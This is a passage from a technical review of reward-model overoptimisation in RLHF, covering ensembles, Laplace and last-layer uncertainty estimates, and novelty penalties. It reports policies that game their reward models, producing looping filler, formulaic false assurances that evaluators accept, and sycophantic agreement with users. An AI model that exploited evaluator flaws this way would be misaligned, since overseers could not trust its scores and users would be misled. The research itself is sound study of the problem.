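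Coste and colleagues generated the data needed to settle this. For each of 1,000 prompts, they had 12,500 responses scored by both the proxies and the gold model. They could have ranked the responses by variance and by error and computed the correlation separately for the high-scoring ones, but they don't report it. The closest measurement is still Gleave and Irving's correlation of 0.36, on pairs not selected by score.

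Coste and colleagues left open whether ensembles would help as much when trainers keep collecting new labels. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using the same gold model, proxies with 70 and 160 million parameters, and a policy with 410 million. In each of four rounds, they collected preferences on the latest policy's responses, trained a new proxy, and optimised again. Their ensembles combined the proxies from successive rounds by mean or by minimum. Overoptimisation shrank with each round, but a little remained after the fourth under every design. Pooling the preference data from all rounds helped far more than other ways of handling it, which fits the view that missing data is the main problem in these simulations.

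### What a simulated gold standard leaves out

An ensemble can only be tested on errors that the experiment contains. Coste and colleagues found overoptimisation hard to observe in their best-of-n runs without the flipped labels, so many of the errors in those runs seem to have come from the flipping. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) similarly reports that policies overoptimised when they learned from real human labels, or from 13 simulated annotators with 25% of the labels flipped at random, but not when all the labels came from GPT-4 with one fixed prompt. The single-prompt labels still agreed with people slightly better than those from the 13 annotators did.

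Gao and colleagues found plenty of overoptimisation with perfectly consistent labels, so label noise isn't its only source. But random label flips are easier for an ensemble to detect than some other errors, because they favour no particular type of response. Members that start from different weights and are trained on the data in a different order may therefore fit them differently. Human labellers' shortcuts, such as favouring copied sentences, would push every member in the same direction.

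As with Gleave and Irving's oracle, the test also misses any error that the proxies share with the gold model. Gao and colleagues give the example of a riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, the answer the proxy scored highest was "A sponge", which is correct and had a gold score of 0.48. With 1,000 samples, it was a passage about tornadoes, with a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000 samples, it was an explanation of potholes, with a gold score of 0.55, which is higher than the score for the correct answer.

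One riddle is weak evidence about the averages, but it shows how the measurements can miss an error. The risk is greater when the gold model and the proxies are alike. Gao and colleagues used GPT-3 models for all of them, and they caution that their results might not carry over to real training because reward models' errors are correlated. They also say that the gap between what labellers choose and what people actually want is a second source of overoptimisation, which their design cannot capture.

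Coste and colleagues' gold model was an improvement because it came from a different family from their proxies and had learned from human choices. But like the proxies, it was a language model with a scoring layer, and some of their sample outputs contain factual errors that such a setup can miss. When the prompt asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the policy trained on the minimum proxy score put Seattle-Tacoma about 43 miles away, and the one trained with the variance penalty put it about 70 miles east of the city. The airport is roughly 14 miles south. Proxies of 44 million parameters are too small to check a fact like that, so their agreement about such an answer isn't evidence that it's true.

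The simulation includes some shared errors, which all five small proxies make and the larger gold model doesn't. These evidently weren't bad enough to make the gold reward fall within 12,500 samples. This is evidence in the ensembles' favour, but it concerns the errors of small models imitating a larger one. On human preference data, Eisenstein and colleagues found failures that every member shared and that the policy exploited. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that such shared errors cannot be detected from the members' scores alone.

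### One formula for the three rules

Coste and colleagues presented their rules as sensible heuristics and tuned λ by trying different values. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* derives all three rules from one principle. It first replaces the single score with a probability distribution p over the rewards a response might deserve. The ensemble members' scores, weighted equally, can serve as that distribution.

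An imaginary adversary may then swap p for a gloomier distribution Q, but pays a price τ for each unit of KL divergence between them. The response's effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

effective reward = minimum over Q of [ average reward under Q + τ · KL(Q ‖ p) ]

The best choice for the adversary is to multiply the probability of each reward r by e^(−r/τ) and rescale, which shifts weight towards low rewards. Substituting this back gives

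effective reward = −τ · log( average of e^(−r/τ) under p )

If τ is very large, the adversary can't afford to move and the result is the mean. As τ approaches zero, moving is free and the result is the minimum. If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the formula becomes exactly

effective reward = μ − σ² / (2τ)

This is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2τ), so choosing between the three rules means choosing τ and assuming a shape for p.

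The assumption that scores are normally distributed matters in the case the penalty is meant for. Response B in the table has scores of 0.3, 0.6 and 5.7, which are far from normally distributed. With τ = 1, the exact formula gives it 0.84. The variance penalty with the matching λ of 0.5 gives −0.87, which is lower than any member's score and so lower than any reweighting of the scores could produce. This does no harm here because B is a poor response, but a good response that only one member recognised would be penalised in the same way.

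A variance estimated from five ensemble members is typically off by about 71%. The paper still recommends the variance penalty for small ensembles, because finer details of the distribution are even harder to estimate from five numbers.

The proposal is to set τ equal to the strength of the KL penalty, which would leave no λ to tune. Coste and colleagues ran reinforcement learning with a KL weight of 0.01 and λ = 0.5, whereas the formula would make λ equal to 50. At that level, a standard deviation of only 0.3 points across the members would lower a response's score by 4.5 points. The paper proposing this rule allows the two strengths to differ, and suggests that a freely tuned λ may be making up for poorly calibrated variances. It does not test the recommended value experimentally.

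The mathematics does not require pessimism either. The same paper uses Bayesian reasoning to derive a formula with the opposite sign, in which uncertainty raises the effective reward to μ + σ²/(2τ) for a normal distribution. The minus sign in the pessimistic formula comes from assuming an adversary, which is reasonable if one expects training to push the policy towards the reward model's mistakes.

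A normal distribution also makes very large errors extremely rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) examines heavy-tailed errors, where very large errors are more common. A policy can then get an arbitrarily high proxy reward, even with the KL penalty subtracted, while doing almost no better than the starting policy on what people value. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, the KL penalty works as intended. For heavy-tailed rewards, *A Unifying Lens* suggests basing a penalty on the low end of the reward distribution instead of its variance.

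The formula still needs error tracking, which the paper lists as a prerequisite. With the members' scores as p, response C's distribution runs from 3.4 to 3.6. The adversary can only reweight those scores, so no choice of τ brings the effective reward below 3.4, even though the gold score is 0.5.

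## Ensembles with separately pretrained members, and the errors they still shared

No rule for combining scores can correct an error that every member makes in the same way, so the other option is to build members that make different errors. Gleave and Irving had suggested doing this by pretraining each member separately. Eisenstein and colleagues tried it in 2023 on human preference data, and it helped, but all the members still shared some errors, which reinforcement learning greatly amplified.

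### Twenty-five reward models per task

The researchers pretrained T5, a Google language model, from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The runs at each size differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of web text used for pretraining. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

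Each ensemble had five reward models. In a pretrain ensemble, each model came from a different pretraining run. In a finetune ensemble, the kind used in most earlier work, all five came from the same pretraining run and differed only in fine-tuning.

There were three tasks:

- summarising Reddit posts, with human preferences between summaries;
- continuing a conversation as a helpful assistant, also with human preferences;
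- summarising news articles accurately, where the reward model judged whether the summary followed from the article and learned from labelled examples of inference instead of preferences.

On the two preference tasks, the researchers used their small penalty that pulls every member's scores towards zero. Without it, members' scores could differ by an arbitrary constant on each prompt. This wouldn't change how the mean ranks the responses, but if one member scored every response ten points lower than the others did, the minimum would always be that member's score, and the ensemble would in effect be a single reward model. The median has a similar problem. The news task didn't need the penalty, because its labels applied to single summaries.

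### Alike on held-out data, different on selected responses

The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out data, with a standard deviation in accuracy of at most 1.2 points for any task and size. They differed much more on responses that one of them had selected. The researchers call this underspecification, meaning that the training data do not determine how a reward model scores unfamiliar responses, so those scores depend on incidental details such as the random seed.

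When a 3-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 64 Reddit summaries, it scored its pick 2.21 points above a random summary, on average. The gain was 1.96 points when scored by reward models from the same pretraining run, and 1.68 points, or 76% of the first figure, when scored by models from other runs. That share stays at about 76% in best-of-n selection for every n from 2 to 64, which is what noise in the scores alone would produce. The 76% figure probably overstates how much of the gain is real, since any bias common to all 25 models counts as agreement.

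When two of these reward models with different pretraining were given the same 16 summaries, they chose the same one 40% of the time. The rate was 57% for two models with the same pretraining, and would be 6% by chance.

Disagreement also grew during reinforcement learning. Every 2,000 steps, the researchers sampled five responses per prompt and measured the rank correlation between pairs of reward models. The correlation fell over training, especially with a weak KL penalty, and was lower for pairs with different pretraining. Disagreement is therefore some indication of how far the policy has moved toward responses whose scores are unreliable. But this is only a trend in averages, like the rising variance in the simulated runs.

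### Averaging helped more than penalising disagreement

Eisenstein and colleagues compared the ensembles by win rate, the share of prompts on which the chosen response beat one from the starting policy. The judge was their larger T5-XXL reward model. These are the win rates for the best of 64 Reddit summaries:

| Reward used for selection | 220 million | 770 million | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
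| Single reward model | 68.5% | 79.2% | 85.3% |
| Finetune ensemble, mean | 70.0% | 81.4% | 87.3% |
| Finetune ensemble, mean minus standard deviation | 70.3% | 81.6% | 87.2% |
| Pretrain ensemble, mean | 72.1% | 85.0% | 90.0% |
| Pretrain ensemble, mean minus standard deviation | 73.1% | 84.7% | 89.5% |

Separate pretraining improved the win rate at every size, and by more than a finetune ensemble improved on a single model. This partly supports Gleave and Irving's conjecture that sharing a pretrained model limited ensembles, but they were concerned with disagreement as a guide to error, and most of the benefit here came from averaging. Subtracting the standard deviation changed the win rate by at most one point. On the dialogue task, it lowered the win rate for both kinds of ensemble at all three sizes, by up to 1.9 points.

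Reinforcement learning optimised harder against the reward models' scores. With the smallest reward models on Reddit summaries, weakening the KL penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered the T5-XXL score from −0.46 to −1.78 for a single reward model. With the mean of a pretrain ensemble, the score still fell, but by less, from −0.34 to −0.82. Penalising disagreement between ensemble members had no consistent effect. In one dialogue setting, it lowered a pretrain ensemble's T5-XXL score from 1.22 to 0.64 but raised a finetune ensemble's from 0.04 to 0.24.

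If disagreement had predicted well which responses the mean overrated, subtracting it should have helped more reliably than it did. Coste and colleagues saw clearer gains from a penalty in simulated reinforcement learning, though they subtracted the variance and tuned its weight.

### Five failures that ensembles did not prevent

The researchers also read the trained policies' responses and identified five ways the responses had changed. They measured each change in policies trained on a pretrain ensemble's mean score and in policies trained on its individual members, all with 770 million parameters.

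| Task | Change | In the preference data | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Answers formatted as lists | About 8% of both preferred and rejected answers | About 50% |
| Reddit summaries | Greater length | Preferred summaries slightly longer | Length doubled |
| Reddit summaries | Copying from the post | Preferred summaries copied slightly more | Longest overlap with the post doubled |
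| News summaries | Shorter length | Not applicable | Length fell rapidly |
| News summaries | Fewer numbers | Not applicable | Share of numbers fell rapidly |

On the Reddit task, the policies greatly exaggerated a slight tendency in people's choices, but they did not visibly exaggerate on the dialogue task.

In the news task, by contrast, a reward model could judge factual consistency perfectly and still favour short summaries without figures, because they make fewer claims that could be wrong. The reward doesn't measure whether a summary is informative, so no estimate of uncertainty about factual consistency would flag the problem. This omission may also explain why ensembles of either kind improved only slightly on single reward models in this task.

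Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that every member scored the responses higher for these changes. That fits the length and copying results well. The share of list-formatted answers, though, rose to about 50% for the ensemble but for only three of its five members. The other two may have rewarded lists less, and a mean would ignore that disagreement. The researchers don't report how far the members' scores differed on these answers, so it remains possible that a strong penalty for disagreement would have reduced this failure.

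### How a slight shared preference grows

A very small bias is enough to explain the lists. In the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength λ, a feature that adds the same reward g to every response becomes more common according to

new odds = old odds × e^(g/λ)

The dialogue run used λ = 0.05. The policy had learned from preferred answers, so suppose that it started with lists in 8% of its answers. Moving from 8% to 50% multiplies the odds by 11.5, which requires

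g = 0.05 × log(11.5) ≈ 0.12 points

In the Bradley-Terry model, a lead of 0.12 points means that annotators would choose the list over an otherwise equal answer about 53% of the time. With a preference that weak, lists would make up roughly 8.4% of preferred answers and 7.6% of rejected ones, a difference that would be easy to miss.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a more general condition for one such feature, agreement with a user's false belief. Training makes agreement more common exactly when the average of e^(r/λ) is higher among responses that agree than among those that correct the user. Because this average depends heavily on the largest rewards, a few agreeing responses with very high rewards can satisfy the condition even if corrections score higher on average. The condition also explains why the bias stays small in some policies,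 since a policy that almost never agrees with false claims before training has little agreement to amplify.

Eisenstein and colleagues give a complementary explanation for why the ensembles didn't detect these failures. Earlier research had found that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the decision boundary, where small differences between members change the outcome, but underestimate it far from the training data. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning moves the policy away from the boundary, into regions where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong way, but they did not test this separately.

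Shared errors are consistent with the finding that disagreement grows during training. Suppose three reward models have each learned to score longer summaries higher, adding 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 points per 100 extra characters. At 100 extra characters, their scores span 0.2 points. At 500, they span a full point, but the mean has risen by five points and the lowest score by 4.5. If the extra length is worthless, the error in the mean is five times the disagreement, and taking the minimum removes only a tenth of that error.

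Adding members wouldn't remove the shared errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* includes a theorem about ensembles whose n members are drawn independently from a distribution of training runs. As n grows, a policy trained on the members' mean score performs more like one trained on the average score of the whole distribution, with the difference shrinking in proportion to 1/√n. Averaging cancels errors that vary between runs but leaves any bias in the distribution's average. Separate pretraining widens the distribution, so more of the errors can cancel, but all five T5 runs used the same architecture, web corpus and preference data.

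### Why the simulations were more favourable

Coste and colleagues concluded from their simulation that conservative ensembles practically eliminate overoptimisation in best-of-n. Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic, partly because people's choices contain regularities, such as a slight preference for length, that are absent from random label flips. They also trained each policy roughly to convergence, which gave it more opportunity to drift.

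However, much of the difference comes from how the researchers looked for errors. Judged by T5-XXL alone, the pretrain ensembles did nearly as well as the simulated ones, since the T5-XXL score fell under strong optimisation only when the reward models were the smallest size. The researchers found the other failures by counting lists, characters and numbers. Scores from a prompted PaLM 2 model, which had not learned from the preference data, also fell more during reinforcement learning than T5-XXL's did. PaLM 2 still rated ensembles above single reward models, so their advantage doesn't depend on the choice of judge.

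If a gold model shares the reward models' biases, evaluating them against it won't reveal those biases, even when the preferences come from people. *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) compares several four-member ensembles with a single merged reward model and finds that the merged model is generally better, but the gold model used to evaluate them was trained on the same human preferences as they were.

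### Mixing models from different developers

Five runs of T5 are much more alike than models from different companies. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, show that the choice of base model has a lasting effect on a reward model's values. They had ten leading reward models score every word in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Models built on Meta's Llama ranked words about individual achievement and freedom higher, while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about love and relationships.

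The difference didn't come from the preference data. When reward models were trained on both bases with identical data and settings, the gap was largest at the start and narrowed with training, but it took about 100,000 comparisons to largely disappear. Even then, a gap remained between models built on Alibaba's Qwen and those built on either of the others. An ensemble that mixes base models should therefore disagree more than one that varies only the seed. It is less clear whether this extra disagreement would identify errors, because neither "love" nor "freedom" is a wrong answer.

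Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested a mixed panel of evaluator models on school mathematics problems, where errors are unambiguous. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model without showing it the correct answers. After each solution, an evaluator was asked "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it assigned to "Yes". The evaluators were ordinary prompted language models, not reward models trained on preferences.

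When the Qwen3 model evaluated its own solutions during training, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, close to the result of training on the true answers. But when training continued for much longer, the reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed. The solutions became formulaic, with empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

The researchers then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the Qwen3 model itself, Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo. The reward became noticeably smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The policy had again found templates that most of the evaluators accepted even though the solutions were wrong.

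This is stronger evidence than the T5 result in one respect, because the evaluators came from four developers. Averaging logarithms also means that one low probability reduces the reward considerably. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth gives it 1%, the reward is the same as if all four had given 31%. The collapse therefore suggests that the evaluators rarely disagreed strongly. However, Rentschler and Roberts did not measure the disagreement or penalise it directly, and one of the four evaluators was the model in training.

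Giving a single evaluator the true answer in 1% of its prompts worked better than adding evaluators. The late collapse disappeared, and accuracy declined only slightly.

### Biases common to recent reward models

Whether a mixed panel helps depends on which biases its members share. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested four reward models and three commercial chatbots acting as judges. The reward models had 2 to 27 billion parameters, were built on Gemma and Llama, and were trained on the same preference collection. The researchers rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time while keeping the rest similar, then compared the models' choices with people's.

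The reward models scored the more structured answer, such as a list, higher 89.5% of the time, and the more verbose one higher 60.1% of the time. Across five features, which also included jargon, vagueness and flattery, their rankings differed from those of the majority of people in 39.4% of cases. For jargon and vagueness, they differed in more than half.

The preference for lists is less of an error than it looks. In a sample of the training data, annotators chose the structured response in 65.5% of the pairs where only one response was structured. A reward model that learned this preference exactly would score structured responses about 0.64 points higher, so they would win every comparison between otherwise equal responses. Always choosing the higher-scoring response can therefore turn a moderate human preference into a nearly universal one, even if the scores contain no errors.

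That doesn't explain the results for jargon and vagueness, where people and reward models often made opposite choices. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested four recent reward models, including the leader on a standard benchmark, and one older model. They added a user's wrong answer to questions that the reward model could otherwise get right. The models favoured the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time, with one of the recent models doing so 58% of the time. All five also preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer with an expression of doubt. Their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer expressed doubt.

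The older reward model favoured long answers, while several of the recent ones, whose developers had tried to remove that bias, penalised correct answers for being wordy. Members of a panel that combined these models would disagree about length, and that disagreement would be informative. But they would all be biased in the same direction on agreement with the user and expressions of doubt. The number of errors the panel missed would depend on how often all five models fail on the same question, which the published rates don't show.

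Shared biases are also hard to correct one at a time. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against one of these recent reward models, with and without a penalty on length. The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but it also made the policy express more confidence and get fewer open-ended factual questions right. Neither of these side effects occurred without the penalty. The researchers call this bias substitution, meaning that discouraging one feature shifts the optimisation onto others that also raise the score.

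They reviewed 30 published works on removing such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to tell whether it had removed a bias or only moved it. They prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can make this distinction, even with access to the true reward. They recommend optimising a policy against the corrected reward model and measuring several features of its responses, including ones the correction did not target.

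## Bayesian and distance-based estimates from a single reward model

Training several reward models takes a lot of compute, and keeping them all loaded during reinforcement learning takes a lot of memory. Methods that estimate uncertainty from a single reward model need less of both. Some estimate how tightly the training data constrain the model's weights, and others measure how much a response differs from the training data. Most of these estimates are distance-aware, meaning that they grow as responses become less like the training data. This should help during optimisation, when the members of an ensemble can all misjudge the same unfamiliar responses. But a response's distance from the training data does not determine whether its score is accurate.

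### The Laplace approximation

Training normally produces one set of weights, though many others would fit the comparisons almost as well. Bayesian methods keep a probability distribution over the weights, called the posterior. Computing it exactly is infeasible for a neural network, so researchers often use the Laplace approximation.

The simplest version, the Bayesian linear head in *RewardUQ*, approximates uncertainty only in the last layer's weights, θ. The rest of the network stays fixed and turns each response into a list of features z, and the score is the weighted sum θᵀz. Each training comparison contributes a difference u, the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one.

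1. Find the best-fitting weights by minimising

   L(θ) = −Σ log σ(θᵀuᵢ) + (a/2)‖θ‖²

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The second comes from a prior belief that the weights are near zero, and a is the strength of that prior.

2. Measure the curvature of L at that point. In a direction where L rises steeply, even a small change in the weights fits the data much worse, so the data fix the weights closely. In a flat direction, the data leave them open. The matrix of second derivatives is

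   H = aI + Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) uᵢuᵢᵀ

   where pᵢ is the probability the model gives to the label of comparison i.

3. Treat the posterior as a Gaussian centred on the best-fitting weights, with covariance H⁻¹.

The score of a response with features z then has a standard deviation of

uncertainty(z) = √(zᵀH⁻¹z)

This method works on a reward model that is already trained. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025), for example, applies it to a head of about 512 weights and uses the result to choose which comparisons people should label.

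H depends on the features and the predicted probabilities, but not on whether the predictions were right. Reversing every label and refitting the head on the same features would change the sign of all the weights but leave H unchanged. A reward model that had learned the opposite of what people prefer would therefore have the same estimated uncertainty as one that had learned their preferences correctly.

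### Confident weights in the wrong formula

A small example shows which errors this estimate can miss. Suppose a response has two features, and feature 1 is its length. The training set has 99 comparisons, in each of which the two responses differ by one unit of feature 1 and not at all in feature 2. The prior strength is 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each comparison add 1 to the curvature instead of p(1 − p). Then

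H = diag(100, 1)

Suppose the learned reward is z₁. In the training data, z₁ runs from 0 to 1 and equals the true reward. Above 1, extra length lowers the true reward, which is 2 − z₁.

| Response | Learned reward | True reward | Error | Reported uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z = (1, 0), as long as any in training | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| z = (3, 0), three times as long | 3 | −1 | 4 | 0.3 |
| z = (0, 3), short but with an unfamiliar second feature | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

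At (3, 0) the error is 4, which is 13 times the reported uncertainty. With the proper Bradley-Terry weights, the uncertainty would be about 0.66, and the error would still be six times as large. More data of the same kind would make the mismatch worse, since with 9,999 comparisons the reported uncertainty falls to 0.03 while the error remains 4.

The estimate grows with distance, tripling between the first row and the second. But it measures only uncertainty about the weights, given the features and the assumption that reward is linear in them. Under that assumption, 99 comparisons determine the slope well enough to give a confident prediction at any length. H does not account for the possibility that the relationship is nonlinear.

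A real reward model is more flexible because training shapes its features as well as its head, so one of those features could level off at the right length. But if no training response is longer than 1, the data don't favor a feature that levels off.

The third row shows the opposite case, a score that happens to be right but has high uncertainty. The uncertainty is reasonable because the comparisons never varied feature 2, so the reward model couldn't learn its value. Discounting uncertain scores would penalise this harmless response ten times as heavily as the badly overrated one.

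### Laplace estimates in best-of-n

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, applied the approximation to a reward model's LoRA adapters instead of only its head. The score is not a linear function of these weights, so they replaced the network with a straight-line approximation around the trained weights. The variance of a score is then

Λ = gᵀΣg

where Σ is the posterior covariance of the adapter weights and g records how much the score changes with each of them. This takes in more of the network than a linear head does. It still describes only small changes around one trained solution.

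Yang and colleagues tested their method in Coste and colleagues' best-of-n setting, with the same 7-billion-parameter gold model, 12,500 responses per prompt and a 70-million-parameter proxy. When responses were chosen by the proxy's plain scores, their gold reward began to fall at large n. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation or the variance from the scores improved the gold reward considerably, and the two penalties performed about equally well. The penalty on the chosen responses also grew with n, which Yang and colleagues take as a sign that the method produces appropriate uncertainty on unfamiliar text.

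In one respect this evidence is cleaner than the ensemble results, because it doesn't involve averaging. The same proxy supplied the scores with and without the penalty, so the gain must come from the penalty.

The penalty could have raised the gold reward without identifying which individual scores were wrong. With the plain proxy, the gold reward peaks before 12,500 samples, so a penalty that merely favours typical responses would raise it by moving the choice back towards what a smaller n would have picked. Ruling this out would require showing that the penalised choice beats the plain proxy's choice at the plain proxy's best n.

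Adding the Laplace penalty to an ensemble also improved on using the ensemble's mean score alone. Yang and colleagues assumed that the m members' posteriors are independent, so the variance of the mean is (1/m²)ΣΛᵢ. With five members that each have a variance of 1, the mean would have a variance of 0.2. That is too low if the members share errors, as the T5 ensembles did. The formula also doesn't account for disagreement between the members' scores.

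The paper also gives an example of the problem these penalties are meant to solve. After long reinforcement learning against a proxy, a policy was asked to name a company that gives back to the community. It wrote a few sentences about transparency and then looped through phrases such as "ensure compliance and ensure quality". The proxy scored this response 7.1, while the gold model scored it −0.9.

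Yang and colleagues do not report the Laplace uncertainty for that response. A distance-aware estimate measures how far a response is from the training data in the network's representation. A human reader would find this response nothing like a normal answer, but if the network represents it mainly as formal prose about good corporate conduct, it may be close to ordinary responses. The uncertainty could then be low, and this would also help explain the high score.

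### A confidence width from the last layer

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use a similar formula based on the reward model's last-layer features, e. They sum over both responses in every training comparison:

M = aI + Σ eeᵀ

width(e) = b√(eᵀM⁻¹e)

The factor b depends on the data and the required confidence level. Developers can compute M⁻¹ once, after which each new response needs little extra computation.

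M uses the features of each response, while H uses the difference between the two responses' features. This matters when the responses share a feature. Suppose both responses in all 99 comparisons have a politeness of 1. People's choices then give no information about how much politeness is worth. For a response that differs only in having a politeness of 3, H gives an uncertainty of 3, but M gives about 0.2 (with b = 1) because the training set contains 198 polite responses. M measures how familiar a feature is, so it can be low even when the reward model has learned nothing about that feature's worth.

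Zhang and colleagues support the width with a theorem. With high probability,

|true reward − learned reward| ≤ width + constant

The proof assumes an infinitely wide network and a technical condition on its neural tangent kernel, which describes how training on one example changes the output on others. The researchers note that related work on language models has used similar assumptions successfully.

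The weak point is the constant, which allows for the difference between the network's learned features and the ideal ones. Zhang and colleagues drop it because it is the same for every response. But the constant is an upper limit on a quantity that varies between responses and would include any error from a wrong formula. In the length example, with b = 1, the width is at most 0.3 and the error is 4, so the constant would have to be at least 3.7. Dropping it would leave out nearly all of the error.

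They concentrate on the last layer because pretraining gives a language model broadly useful features, while the last layer depends entirely on the preference data. Earlier studies support this reasoning, since retraining only the last layer fixed networks that had relied on misleading cues. But reward-model training usually adjusts the whole network, so the preference data can distort the features too.

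### Testing the width against the true gap

The strongest direct evidence that a single reward model's uncertainty can track its error comes from an experiment in the same paper. Zhang and colleagues trained two 13-billion-parameter gold models, one for dialogue and one for Reddit summaries. They used each to label comparisons for a 7-billion-parameter proxy, and flipped 30% of the labels at random. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against the proxy for 1,500 steps, with no KL penalty, to provoke as much overoptimisation as possible. Every ten steps they recorded the proxy reward, the gold reward and the width for the policy's responses.

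The width rose as the gap between proxy and gold reward grew, on both tasks. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter reward models, together roughly as large as the single 7-billion model, did worse. On the summaries, disagreement among its members didn't rise steadily with the gap, even when the ensemble was increased to five. The researchers suggest that the smaller models had learned the preferences less well.

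This test comes closer to what trainers need than Gleave and Irving's, because it uses responses that a policy produced while optimising the score. But the gap and the width both tend to grow as training continues, as error and disagreement did in the ensemble runs, so even the training step number would correlate with the gap. Zhang and colleagues show the relationship in plots without giving a correlation coefficient, so their result can't be compared numerically with Gleave and Irving's 0.36.

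The test isn't trivial, however, since the smaller ensemble failed it on summaries. So, in part, did a Gaussian process, a Bayesian method that the researchers tried on the same last-layer features. It doesn't assume that the reward is a straight line. It assumes only that responses with similar features have similar rewards, with similarity measured by

k(e, e′) = exp(−‖e − e′‖² / 2l²)

where l sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. Far from all the training responses, its uncertainty approaches a maximum. If l is short enough, it would report nearly that maximum for both the overlong response (3, 0) and the harmless one (0, 3).

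On dialogue, the Gaussian process did about as well as the width. On summaries, its uncertainty rose sharply between steps 100 and 500, while the proxy and gold rewards were still close together. This is probably because the policy's summaries became unfamiliar before their scores became wrong. The researchers preferred the width partly because it stayed low during this period. That was reasonable, but they chose the method using the same results they present as evidence for it, so a new task would be a fairer test.

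### Penalising the average response

The usual way to use such a width is to subtract it from each response's score. Zhang and colleagues' method, AdvPO, instead looks for the head weights within the confidence region that make the policy's average response look worst, compared with a set of reference responses such as human-written ones. The resulting penalty is

b√(dᵀM⁻¹d)

where d is the average feature vector of the policy's responses minus that of the reference responses.

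This penalty is never larger than the average of the separate penalties, and it can be much smaller. Suppose the head's weight on a feature is uncertain, and one response lies two units above the reference on that feature while another lies two units below. Both responses have large widths, but an error in the weight raises one score by as much as it lowers the other, so the average score is unaffected and AdvPO subtracts nothing.

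A test of this with real preferences used 7-billion-parameter reward models and policies trained on human comparisons. GPT-4 judged pairs of responses twice, with the order swapped, and three people decided the cases where its two judgments conflicted or it declared a tie.

| Comparison | Dialogue: wins / losses | Reddit summaries: wins / losses |
|---|---|---|
| Width subtracted from each score, against no penalty | 33.5% / 27.0% | 50% / 30% |
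| AdvPO, against no penalty | 31.0% / 20.0% | 75% / 18% |
| AdvPO, against no penalty but with references | 35.5% / 25.0% | 55% / 39% |

The first row best isolates the effect of the width, because both policies learned from a single reward model of the same size. On dialogue, it shows 67 wins and 54 losses over 200 prompts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The result on summaries, 50 wins and 30 losses, is more convincing.

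AdvPO's large lead on summaries came mostly from the reference responses. It beat plain reinforcement learning by 57 percentage points, but its lead was only 16 points when the comparison policy also had references. The researchers also chose AdvPO's final version partly by checking that uncertainty had stopped rising, whereas for plain reinforcement learning they chose the version with the highest reward. Some of the benefit may therefore come from choosing a better point to stop training, and a rough average measure of uncertainty is enough for that.

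*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses doubt about the head differently again. It computes how far the head's weights would have to move before a response that scores above the others in its group would score below them:

radius = (score − group average) / ‖features − average features‖

If the radius is small, a slight error in the weights could reverse the direction in which training pushes the policy. Like the other last-layer methods, this method takes the features as given.

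### Penalising unfamiliar responses

Unfamiliarity can also be measured without a posterior. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) penalised novelty by adapting a technique that rewards game-playing agents for exploring new situations. They trained a small network on ordinary responses from the policy to predict the activations in a reward model's tenth layer. The network predicts worse on text unlike its training data, so they used its squared error as a novelty score and subtracted a multiple of that score from the reward.

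Yu and colleagues trained the novelty network only on responses to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They then tested it on new GSM8K problems, harder mathematics (MATH-500) and varied reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench Hard). The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and a checker compared its final answers with the correct ones. The table gives the best accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

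| Test set | Reward model | Novelty penalty only | Reward model with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

The penalty clearly limited the damage from optimisation. But on the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model and choosing the least novel response worked best. This is good evidence that typical responses were better than the ones the reward model scored highly, but weaker evidence that novelty measures the reward model's error. If the penalty had identified the errors well, the combined score should have done better than novelty alone.

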